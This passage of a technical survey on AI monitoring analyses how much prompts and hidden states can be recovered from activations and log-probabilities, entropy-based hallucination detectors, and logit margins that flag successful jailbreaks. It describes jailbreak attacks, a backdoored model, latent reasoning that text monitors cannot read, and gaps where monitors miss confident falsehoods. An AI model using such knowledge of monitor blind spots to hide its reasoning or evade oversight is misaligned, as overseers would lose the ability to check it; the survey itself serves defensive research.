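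Sampling also preserves some of the information, because less likely tokens then appear from time to time. An argument in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* shows how much this could reveal. Suppose a model answers many questions x at a temperature of 1 with a fixed hidden prompt s\*. An observer with the weights tries a candidate prompt s and calculates the average surprise of the answers. With unlimited answers, it equals

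average of H(p(· | x, s\*)) + average of KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

where p(· | x, s) is the distribution of answers to x under prompt s. The first term is the entropy of the answers and doesn't depend on the candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. Different prompts almost surely give different distributions, so only the true prompt minimises the sum.

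In principle, an observer who has the model's weights and enough sampled answers can identify a hidden prompt from text alone. The prompt must stay the same across those answers, so the result doesn't cover a memory that changes during a conversation. It also doesn't cover a single answer.

### Different prompts lead to different final vectors

Under the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, the final-layer vector at the last token identifies the whole context. The context and the weights together determine every activation at every layer, including anything the model computed early and later cancelled. In exact arithmetic, the final vector therefore determines every target property.

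Recovering the context from the last vector alone is much harder. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors at all token positions in one layer, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as having exactly one correct answer that is difficult to compute.

With vectors for all positions, recovery tolerates some error. Suppose the algorithm has already recovered the beginning of the prompt. Each possible next token would give a different vector, and Δ is the smallest distance between any two of these. The algorithm still finds the right token if the error in the recorded vector is less than Δ/2. The delay embedding theorems don't provide this kind of margin.

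Nikolaou and colleagues tested the prompt-recovery algorithm on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits. It recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts exactly, taking about two minutes on average for Mistral and nine for Llama. The algorithm uses gradients to decide which tokens to try next, so it tried only about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary at each position.

They also searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest final vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and none collided. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits caused no collisions in any model they tried. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations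 to eight bits.

These results also affect how a monitor should store its data. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that logs hidden vectors is keeping a practically lossless copy of the user's input. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored vectors should therefore be subject to the same data-protection rules as prompts. An entropy log is much less of a privacy risk because it holds less information.

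### What the next-token distribution gives away

The full next-token distribution reveals nearly as much as the final vector. Each margin between two tokens is a linear function of that vector, so a monitor that has the output matrix can solve for the vector. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer without the matrix can still recover the vector up to a linear change of coordinates. For Qwen2.5-7B, this takes 3,585 log-probabilities, which give 3,584 margins over one fixed reference token, if the corresponding rows of the output matrix are independent. Because some rows are almost linear combinations of others, Nazir and colleagues used about 100 extra tokens chosen at random.

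A linear change of coordinates does not affect what a linear probe can read, because the probe's weights can be changed to match. A linear probe on these 3,585 log-probabilities can therefore read any property that a linear probe can read from the final vector. It may not be able to read a property that is linearly readable only in a middle layer.

The same linear structure can reveal facts about the model itself. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) measured how many dimensions the outputs of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo occupied, and used this to estimate the width of its residual stream, which OpenAI had not published, at about 4,096.

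Several groups have trained a second model, called an inverter, to recover a hidden prompt from the next-token distributions that the first model produces. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained one on 2.33 million prompts. From a single distribution, it recovered 27 per cent of test prompts exactly for Llama-2 7B and 23 per cent for the chat version. A similar inverter given only sampled text from the chat version recovered none, but a later text-based method recovered 21 per cent in a comparison by Nazir and colleagues.

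Nazir and colleagues gave their inverter the distributions from several successive tokens. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24 per cent of prompts exactly from one distribution, 41 per cent from 16 and 51 per cent from 64. In theory, a single exact distribution already identifies the prompt, so the extra distributions help by making information that is already in the first one easier for the inverter to use. The inverter could recover some words of the prompt only after several tokens, often when the model was about to repeat or paraphrase them.

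The inverter's success varied with the kind of prompt. It recovered 60 per cent of programming requests to Llama 2 Chat exactly, but only 13 per cent of prompts from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it recovered 33 per cent of prompts like those in its training data. It did much worse on system prompts, scoring between 34 and 38 out of 100 for overlap between true and recovered tokens on two collections, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues suggest that later training discourages models from revealing system prompts.

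### How much survives in a few numbers

Monitors that use output signals have far fewer than 3,585 numbers per token. Morris and colleagues replaced part of each distribution with average values and found that prompt recovery stayed poor until they restored almost all of the original values. Another experiment, in which they changed one word in the first sentence of Wikipedia texts and measured the effect on later predictions, suggests why. Further along in the text, the change barely affected the probabilities of likely tokens, but small differences remained among unlikely tokens, which contribute very little to entropy.

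The inverter had been trained on complete distributions, and that alone may explain why it did badly when numbers were missing. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, avoided this problem by training a separate probe for each amount of information. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes to predict facts about the image from either the residual stream or the largest logits for that word.

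From the residual stream, the probes predicted almost everything about the image with near-perfect accuracy, whether or not the question had mentioned it. Only the object's position was harder to predict. The two leading logits, for "yes" and "no", mostly revealed things that changed the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Given more logits, the probes could also predict facts irrelevant to the answer. After a question about a blue sphere, for instance, they could predict its size and material.

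This suggests that a few numbers can be informative about a safety-relevant property if that property affects the next token, and much less informative if it doesn't. Entropy is even less informative than the two logits because it doesn't show whether "yes" or "no" had the higher logit.

### Why these results don't extend to entropy

The table lists what an observer needs for each of the main results on recovery.

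| Result | What the observer needs | What the observer can recover | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, first theorem | At least as many emitted tokens as the window holds | The tokens in the window | Proof |
| *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* | Unlimited sampled answers and the weights | A fixed hidden prompt | Proof |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, theorem | The exact final vector and the weights | The whole context, in principle | Proof |
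| Nikolaou and colleagues, algorithm | One layer's vectors at every position, and the weights | The whole prompt | Proof and experiment |
| Nazir and colleagues, theorem | One more log-probability than the final vector has numbers | The final vector, up to a linear change of coordinates | Proof |
| Nazir and colleagues, inverter | Up to 64 such sets of log-probabilities, and training prompts | About half of ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat | Experiment |

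Every result in the table requires either the tokens themselves or thousands of numbers at a time. The proof of the first theorem by Liu and colleagues fails for an entropy record because it matches each place in the window to a token in the record, and an entropy record contains no tokens. The injectivity theorem applies to whole vectors. A similar argument probably works for exact entropy, but at realistic precision entropy has too few distinct values to tell all contexts apart.

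The text also gives only the contents of the window. An observer who has the text and the weights can compute the activations, and so doesn't need a record of the entropy. Entropy may be useful to an observer who has neither, but none of these theorems applies to that case.

Knowing a model's complete state doesn't reveal how it will behave. Liu and colleagues conclude that a language model without hidden prompts can't be used as a Trojan horse, meaning a system that conceals harmful instructions from its user. That holds for instructions hidden in the state, but a developer can also train a model to respond harmfully to an innocent-looking phrase. A user who knew every token in the window still wouldn't know what that phrase would trigger without running the model or understanding its activations.

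### Reasoning without emitted tokens

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every step then passes through a token. A token from a vocabulary of 152,064 can pass on at most 17.2 bits. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a newer design, the continuous-thought model, which uses the hidden vector at one position, instead of a token, as the input for the next. It does this for a set number of positions and then returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B and 16-bit arithmetic, each vector would have room for 57,344 bits, though the model would use only part of this.

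The window then contains vectors that never appear in the text, so the first theorem by Liu and colleagues no longer applies. It applies again only once the answer is long enough to push all the vectors out of the window. Continuous-thought models resemble the designs in the second theorem, but that theorem shows only that some such designs hide their state from a reader of the text, not whether any particular trained model does.

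*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that fills the hidden positions deterministically, so anyone with the weights and the full input can recompute the same vectors. But the reasoning is no longer readable, and a developer who wants to know what the model was working on has to interpret the vectors.

Monitoring entropy is also harder because the model emits no tokens while it reasons in this way. Software could still multiply each hidden vector by the output matrix and calculate an entropy. But training in this design scores only the visible tokens, so it doesn't directly teach the hidden vectors to predict a next token, and the result might mean something quite different from ordinary token entropy. Without this calculation, a delay embedding has no readings between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, which is when the reasoning happens.

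Other models do the extra computation within a single token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same block of four layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. With two ordinary layers before the loop and two after it, 32 repetitions amount to 132 layers. The window still contains only tokens, so the first theorem by Liu and colleagues still applies. But a monitor gets only one entropy value per token, so each value summarises more computation when the loop runs more times.

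This design also makes the activations harder to reproduce exactly, because the loop starts from a random vector that is not in the text. Geiping and colleagues designed the loop to settle into the same state from any starting point, and they feed the input in again at every repetition to help it settle. If it does, a second run should give nearly the same final activations; otherwise, the observer also needs the random starting vectors.

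Someone who can see a model's activations may still be able to monitor its reasoning when that reasoning isn't readable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee on a continuous-thought model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Probes on the model's continuous vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the visible output looked harmless.

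## Entropy and log-probability histories as detectors of wrong answers

Researchers can train a monitor on labelled examples even without a proof that entropy reveals the property they want to detect. They have done this most often for wrong answers, because they can check an answer against a reference. They usually call these errors hallucinations, a term that covers both false statements and statements that a supplied document doesn't support.

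The delay embedding theorems suggest a test for such detectors. A delay embedding depends on the order of its readings. If a detector also uses order, shuffling the readings within each answer should make it worse, even after retraining on the shuffled data. A detector that uses only the average or the largest value would do just as well as before.

### Averages and peaks

The simplest detector averages the entropy over the whole answer. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, call this average the entropy production rate and calculate it from the 15 most likely tokens at each position. They gave trivia questions to four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and another model judged each answer against a reference. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 95.7 per cent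 of 1,333 answers. The entropy production rate had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on the model. SelfCheckGPT, which generates ten more answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, scored between 0.70 and 0.81 and needed far more computation.

They also trained a weighted version. Let s(k, j) = −p log₂ p be the entropy contribution of the k-th likeliest token at position j. The score is

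β₀ + Σ βₖ × (mean of s(k, j) over j) + Σ γₖ × (maximum of s(k, j) over j)

with both sums over the 15 ranks k. Logistic regression sets the 31 weights using labelled answers. The maxima are there because a single moment of high uncertainty may give away an error in an otherwise confident answer. This raised the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. On a second set of questions, with the weights learned from the first, it was between 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 for the plain average. The study doesn't test the weights and the maxima separately, so either could account for the gain.

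Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, also combine an average with a maximum. They pool the token entropies of correct answers and let F(h) be the fraction of them that are at most h. Their score for a new answer is

√( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

They tested it on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers per model and dataset and GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for mean entropy alone and 0.562 for answer length, so adding the maximum made almost no difference in the typical case. They built F and measured its performance on the same answers, so even 0.653 could be slightly optimistic.

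They argue that the shape of the entropy distribution carries information beyond its mean. After they subtracted each group's mean, the distributions for wrong and correct answers differed significantly in all 80 combinations, compared with 72 without the subtraction. But most token entropies lie close to zero, so subtracting different means moves the two groups' clusters to different places, and the test may detect a difference that the subtraction created. The near-tie in AUROC is better evidence of how much the shape helps.

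The study also proves that errors become exponentially rare as answers get longer, if token entropies are independent draws and wrong answers have a higher mean and maximum. For an answer of m tokens, a vocabulary of d tokens and a threshold g above the mean for correct answers, the limit on the false-alarm rate is

exp(−2mg² / (ln d)²)

This limit is very weak at realistic lengths. With 128 tokens, a vocabulary of 152,064 and a threshold 0.1 nats above the mean, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 98 per cent.

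### Bursts and rebounds

Two answers can have the same average entropy even if one is mildly uncertain throughout and the other swings between certainty and confusion. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, propose that the swings are a better sign of faulty reasoning. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score counts two kinds of event in a series of entropies H₁, H₂, …:

- **A burst** is a rise of more than 1.36 over w tokens, so that H at t + w exceeds H at t by more than this threshold.
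- **A rebound** is a token whose entropy is more than 1.33 above the lowest value so far.

The score is half the total number of events, multiplied by 1 plus the variance of the series. The study doesn't give the window w, so we use w = 2 for an invented series of eight entropies:

0.1, 0.2, 1.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.0

The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.39. There are two bursts, from 0.1 to 1.6 and from 0.0 to 1.5. Both peaks also count as rebounds, because each is 1.5 above the lowest value before it. The score is ½ × (2 + 2) × (1 + 0.39) = 2.78.

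The same eight values can appear in other orders without changing the mean or the variance:

| Order of the values | Bursts | Rebounds | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.2, 1.6, 0.1, 0.0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.78 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 1.6, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.78 |
| 1.6, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling the entropies of a long answer would probably change the score only a little, although the score does depend on order and falls to zero when the entropies only decrease. A real answer has hundreds of tokens, most with entropy near zero, so the lowest value so far is close to zero after the first few tokens. From then on, every token with entropy above about 1.33 counts as a rebound. Most of these tokens also count as bursts, because the token w places earlier usually had low entropy. The score is therefore close to a count of high-entropy tokens,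 multiplied by the variance term.

The count also grows with length. Writing the first series twice in a row doubles the score to 5.56 but doesn't change the mean or variance. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the score with answer length alone, which is a serious gap if wrong answers tend to be longer.

They evaluated it on mathematics problems, counting a response as correct if its final answer was correct. For 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the AUROC was 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Among the tenth of responses with the lowest scores, 91.1 per cent were correct, compared with 61.0 per cent when selecting by mean entropy.

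These figures combine four benchmarks, from primary-school problems to a difficult competition, and three sampling temperatures, so some of the AUROC may come from recognising hard problems or a high temperature. A second experiment avoids this by comparing responses to the same problem. The model generated many responses, and each response counted as a vote for its final answer, with lower-scoring responses given more weight. With the largest pool of responses, this method picked the right answer for 60.6 per cent of problems, compared with 46.2 per cent for a simple majority vote and 50.9 per cent for weighting by mean entropy.

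So the score does carry information about individual responses, but the comparison with mean entropy is not quite fair. Both signals were converted to weights with the same formula, 1/(value + 0.1), although the new score covers a much wider range. In a pair of examples from the paper, the correct response has a score of 7.9 and a mean entropy of 0.16, while the incorrect one has a score of 110.8 and a mean entropy of 0.57. The correct response would get about 14 times the weight of the incorrect one under the new score, but only 2.6 times under mean entropy. Mean entropy was also the better signal on one of the four benchmarks, AMC23, where it reached 60.8 per cent and the new score 55.8.

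### A network that reads the whole record

Shapiro and colleagues trained a neural network on the log-probability history itself instead of choosing a formula. For each token, their detector, HALT, receives 20 log-probabilities and five values computed from them, including entropy. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. HALT then averages the network's output over the 15 per cent of positions where it responds most strongly, and converts this average into a probability of hallucination.

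They trained it on about 60,000 labelled responses from existing collections and tested it on 8,114 others. The labels came from human annotators, crowd workers and, for reasoning tasks, a mixture of rules, GPT-4 and human checks. In most of the experiments, the researchers ran finished responses through Llama 3.1-8B, which hadn't written them, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to each token. This measures how predictable the text is to Llama, not how uncertain the model that wrote it was.

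The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases the detector finds. A detector that always gives the same verdict therefore has a low macro-F1. HALT scored 0.670 using log-probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B, while a classifier trained on only the text of the same responses scored 0.619. HALT's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for response length alone, so length explains little of its success.

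Detectors trained separately for eight models, ranging from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.59 and 0.67. But when Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to log-probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.540. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes would score 0.507. The detector had therefore learned patterns largely specific to one model, so operators would need labelled examples for each model they monitor.

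In smaller tests, Llama 3.1-8B wrote the answers itself. The AUROC then varied widely between tasks, from 0.90 for questions about short passages to 0.65 for questions in a conversation and 0.59 for news summaries.

### Does the order of the values matter?

None of these four studies shuffled the signal values. Shuffling can't change the scores of three of the detectors in the table, because their formulas contain only means and maxima.

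| Detector | Can shuffling change the score? | Result | Result for a simpler signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy production rate | No | AUROC 0.75–0.81 | None simpler tested |
| Its weighted version | No | AUROC 0.82–0.86 | 0.75–0.81 for mean entropy |
| Entropy fingerprint | No | Median AUROC 0.653 | 0.652 for mean entropy |
| EDIS | Yes, but probably little in long answers | AUROC 0.804 | 0.673 for mean entropy |
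| HALT | Yes | Macro-F1 0.670 | 0.430 for summary statistics |

HALT reports the largest gap between classifiers that receive summary statistics for each response and networks that read the full sequence. The better of its two summary classifiers scored 0.430, while its seven sequence networks scored between 0.551 and 0.670. Shapiro and colleagues take this as proof that how uncertainty develops over time matters.

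This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token order, because a sequence network can also respond to unusual patterns within a single token's 20 log-probabilities, which the summary may have averaged away. The summary classifiers' score of 0.430 is also below the 0.507 for random guessing, which suggests that they gave almost everything the same label. A badly placed threshold can cause that even when the underlying signal is useful.

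The gap is much smaller when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents, HALT scored 0.707, and the best single average, which needs no training beyond choosing a threshold, scored 0.663. On another collection, FAVA, the figures were 0.613 and 0.539.

Other ablations give some indirect evidence that order matters. Only one of HALT's five computed values compares neighbouring tokens, and adding it as the last input raised macro-F1 from 0.660 to 0.670. A network that read in only one direction scored 0.600, compared with 0.670 for the network that read in both. This suggests that later tokens help to interpret earlier ones, but the gain could also come from other differences between the two networks. Only a shuffling test would show whether order is responsible.

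Villani and colleagues measured how strongly each token's entropy correlates with the next token's. The median correlation was 0.061, and for 80.5 per cent of answers it was within the range expected from independent values. They use this to justify ignoring the order of the values. But a low correlation rules out only a simple linear relationship. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) produces a chaotic series with zero correlation between successive values, even though each value determines the next. Delay embedding works on such series. Many of the answers were also short, and a short series rarely gives enough evidence to reject independence.

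A token's position could also affect the signal. When a model invents a researcher's name, the first token may be uncertain, but the rest of the name can then follow with near certainty, and later sentences can present the invented person as real. The signal should then be strongest where the error starts and weaken over the rest of the false passage. HALT's results are consistent with this, since averaging over the strongest 15 per cent of responses beat averaging over all positions by 1.8 points. Moslonka and colleagues found that their detector raised more false alarms at the beginning of answers, where probability can be spread across several ways of phrasing the same fact. A detector could learn to discount the first few tokens using only the position of each value, without a delay embedding.

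### Why entropy should track correctness

Entropy describes the model's predictions, while correctness depends on the world, so a link between them needs an explanation. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state a condition under which reasoning that makes a model more certain also tends to bring it closer to the truth. They use answer entropy, the uncertainty about the final answer given the reasoning so far, which is different from token entropy. For each step in the reasoning, let

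δ = answer entropy before the step − answer entropy after it

Δ = ln P(correct answer after the step) − ln P(correct answer before it)

The assumption is that, among steps with δ above zero, the average of Δ is positive. Individual steps may still mislead.

The definition of entropy doesn't guarantee that the correct answer becomes more likely as entropy falls. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 12, a probability of 0.4, the wrong answer 15 also 0.4, and a third answer 0.2. It then makes an arithmetic mistake, after which it gives 15 a probability of 0.95 and 12 a probability of 0.05. The answer entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.20 nats, while the probability of the correct answer falls to an eighth of what it was.

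Training can provide the missing link, because a model that learns to predict text also learns how reasoning in its training data relates to the answers that follow. The paper proves this for a sufficiently accurate model. If the training data pair good reasoning with correct answers, the model is likely to learn this pairing. General web text doesn't reliably pair them, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expected the assumption to fail in base models, which are trained only to predict text. They also expected it to weaken on problems too hard for the model and on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

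Testing the assumption itself at every step would have taken too much computation. Instead, they paused the reasoning at regular points, generated 16 continuations from each, and used the final answers to estimate the answer entropy and the probability of the correct answer. They calculated the correlation between answer entropy and −ln P(correct answer) along each chain of reasoning. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to gain probability as the model becomes more certain. The table gives average correlations for some of the 16 models they tested.

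| Model | Primary-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition algebra (MATH) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in every pair shown here. The correlation also rose from negative to positive as the researchers trained a small Gemma base model on worked solutions. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models that training causes the link. However, the Qwen row shows that base models can have the link too.

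In the last row, the same reasoning model goes from 0.80 to −0.77. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such reversals to difficulty. The set-up may explain part of this one, because it stopped all reasoning after 600 tokens and treated a missing answer as one of the possible answers. A model that reasons at length could then have become more and more certain to run out of tokens before answering.

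They also shuffled the text itself, putting the tokens of the reasoning so far in random order before generating the continuations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, the correlation on primary-school problems fell from 0.80 to 0.02, and it fell to around zero or below for the three other models they tried. The effect therefore depends on the reasoning being coherent, not just on its length. This test doesn't show whether a detector benefits from seeing entropy values in order, because the values came from a different, scrambled text.

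Token-entropy detectors also rely on uncertainty about the final answer affecting the probabilities of the tokens the model is writing now. This may not happen while the model copies out the question, for instance. However, comparing whole responses with each other can work even where certainty and correctness diverge within a response. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a correlation of −0.54 on the competition algebra, yet weighting its responses by the EDIS score raised accuracy from 47.3 per cent with a simple majority vote to 62.3 per cent on problems from the same benchmark.

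### Errors that leave entropy low

Moslonka and colleagues note that a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will state it with low entropy, and that their method is inherently limited in detecting such errors. Villani and colleagues make the same point statistically, noting that no test of the entropy distribution can separate wrong answers from correct ones if both have the same distribution.

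A rough calculation shows how much confident errors lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose a fraction c of errors look exactly like correct answers, and the detector perfectly separates the rest from correct answers. It will rank each confident error as more suspect than a random correct answer only half the time, so the AUROC is 1 − c/2. If 40 per cent of errors are confident, the AUROC is 0.8. An operator who sets the threshold to avoid false alarms will miss all the confident errors.

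Wrong answers can even have lower entropy than correct ones. On RAGTruth, Shapiro and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.37 for mean entropy, which means that hallucinated responses usually had lower entropy than faithful ones. Llama hadn't written these responses, so the result may not hold for a model's own text. But it shows that flagging high-entropy responses can do worse than guessing when the type of text changes. The negative correlations for base models suggest that the same problem may occur with a model's own reasoning.

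### Predicting an error without recovering a state

A signal can have a high AUROC for detecting wrong answers just because it separates hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 10 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones wrong. If entropy is high for every hard question and low for every easy one, but otherwise unrelated to whether the answer is right, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers would be 0.77, in the same range as several of the results above. Yet entropy would not help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

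Comparisons that keep the question the same are therefore more informative. Zhu and colleagues' voting experiment is one, and Moslonka and colleagues provide another, using 50 questions about a company's annual report. Their models answered each question both with and without the relevant pages, and the detector had to identify the answers written without them. The entropy production rate had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.91, and the weighted version between 0.82 and 0.94, even though its weights came from trivia questions. Detecting whether the pages were in the model's context is closer to recovering part of its state than predicting mistakes is. However, the test is small, and a missing document is an unusually large difference between two contexts.

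Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model's internal state. If a country moves its capital, a model's old answer becomes wrong even though its activations stay the same. A detector of wrong answers can therefore only pick up internal conditions that often accompany mistakes, such as when the model has several plausible answers. A safety monitor may instead need to detect whether the model represents its own statement as false. A person who misremembers a date and a person who lies about it both give a wrong answer, but the liar may have been sure of the right date. Similarly, a model that has settled on a false statement could write it with low entropy, and a detector trained on honest mistakes would then lack the signal it relies on.

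## Output signals as detectors of unsafe behaviour

A model that carries out a dangerous request hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and its output may show no more uncertainty than its answer to a harmless question. A detector that relies on uncertainty could therefore miss the unsafe response. Another option is to check whether the words gaining probability belong to a refusal or to a helpful answer.

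### A margin between compliance and refusal

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Researchers usually measure them by attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful response. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) also track how each response develops, using a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. The method doesn't test observability in the control-theory sense.

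The method uses two fixed lists of English words and phrases. One has 21 entries typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and the other has 26 typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". Software splits the phrases into tokens, which gives 36 to 52 tokens per list, depending on the model. At each step t, it averages the ten highest logits in each list and subtracts:

S(t) = average for compliance tokens − average for refusal tokens

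A positive S means that compliance words lead. S(0) is the margin at the end of the prompt, and S̄ is the average margin over the response.

Margins from different models are not directly comparable, so Park and colleagues place successful attacks on a scale between two reference groups. One consists of all harmful requests made with the same attack, and the other of harmless requests in the same format:

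relative position = (successful − all harmful) / (harmless − all harmful)

Each term is a group's average S(0) or S̄, so every combination of model and attack has two relative positions, one for each measure. A value of 0 means that successful attacks have the same average score as harmful requests overall, and 1 means that they have the same average score as harmless ones. In one condition with Llama, S̄ averaged −0.11 for all harmful requests, 0.72 for harmless ones and about 0.59 for successful attacks. The relative position is then (0.59 + 0.11)/(0.72 + 0.11), or about 0.84.

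The experiment covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three attacks (MCM, GCG and DI), with 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled each attack as successful or failed. The table shows six of the twelve combinations. Its last column gives the AUROC of S̄ for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones.

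| Model and attack | Success rate | Relative position of S(0) | Relative position of S̄ | AUROC of S̄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, DI | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Mistral, GCG | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, DI | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, DI | 38.3% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Llama, GCG | 8.3% | 1.01 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen, GCG | 76.7% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The first three rows have nearly the same success rate but different relative positions. Successful attacks on Llama stood out mainly while the model was writing, whereas those on Gemma already stood out before the first token. A developer might want a different defence in each case, but couldn't tell this from the success rate alone.

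Some of the differences come from the scale itself. Successful attacks shifted S̄ towards compliance in both Llama with DI and Mistral with GCG, by about 0.70 and 0.12, yet their second numbers have opposite signs. Mistral's is negative because its harmless requests had a lower average margin than its harmful ones. The scale also depends on the success rate, because the group of all harmful requests includes the successful attacks. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the numerator is only a fifth of the difference between successful and failed attacks.

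The timing of the margin is easier to interpret. The margin favoured compliance before the response but refusal on average during it in 40.0 per cent of failed attacks, compared with only 7.7 per cent of successful ones. Across all 720 responses, the step at which the margin first turned negative predicted success with an AUROC of 0.784, and the average margin over the first five tokens reached 0.771. A simple check for refusal keywords scored 0.748, so the margin's main advantage is that it is available after five tokens.

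Differences between conditions also raise the pooled figures, because some attacks succeed far more often than others. Within single conditions, the AUROC for the first negative step averaged 0.679.

Park and colleagues then used the margin to decide when to stop a response. If the margin hasn't turned negative within five tokens, software replaces the response with a refusal. This cut the overall success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent, but made no difference against MCM on any model. They report no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions. If that is literally true, the margin turned negative within five tokens in every answer to those questions, so a negative margin can't simply mean that the model is refusing.

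The rule did worse on harmless requests in an attack format, stopping 46.0 per cent of them. Adding a condition on S(0) lowered this to 12.6 per cent, but the success rate then fell by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

### Targeted and untargeted signals

Entropy changes with anything that spreads or concentrates probability, including a choice between synonyms. A margin compares words chosen beforehand to capture one property, so it can separate "comply" from "refuse" even when the two cases have identical entropy.

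Entropy can also help detect successful attacks in real responses, probably because refusals tend to use stock phrases. In a check on 60 Llama responses, entropy had an AUROC of 0.898 for successful attacks, compared with 0.932 for S̄, a difference too small to show much with so few responses. The stronger argument for a targeted signal is that a higher value always means the same thing, whereas a harmful response can have higher or lower entropy than a refusal, depending on how many ways there are to word each.

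But a targeted signal only works if the chosen words express the property. With Qwen, the AUROC of S̄ was between 0.52 and 0.60 for all three attacks. Classifiers trained on Qwen's activations averaged 0.75, so the activations contained information about the outcome that these word lists didn't capture.

Park and colleagues also built word lists from the responses themselves, choosing words that were more common in successful attacks than in other responses. Counting these words in the finished text gave an AUROC above 0.93 on the kind of data that produced the lists, but only about 0.65 on average on a different attack or model. The lists associated words such as "phishing" and "scam" with successful attacks and words such as "sleep" and "cooking" with other responses, so they mostly identified the topic.

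Some properties cannot be detected with any list of tokens. A false statement uses the same vocabulary as a true one, and the account number in a misdirected payment consists of ordinary digits.

Targeted signals also require more access than entropy does. When Park and colleagues kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, about 2 to 3 per cent of the refusal tokens remained, and the margin computed from them had almost no correlation with the full margin. A customer who receives only 20 log-probabilities per step can usually estimate entropy but can't use this method.

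### Entropy in the middle layers

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy is more informative at intermediate layers than at the output. They used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the output matrix, as if the model ended there. This gives a next-token distribution for that layer. The entropy of that distribution is still one number per token, but computing it requires activations, so it isn't an output signal.

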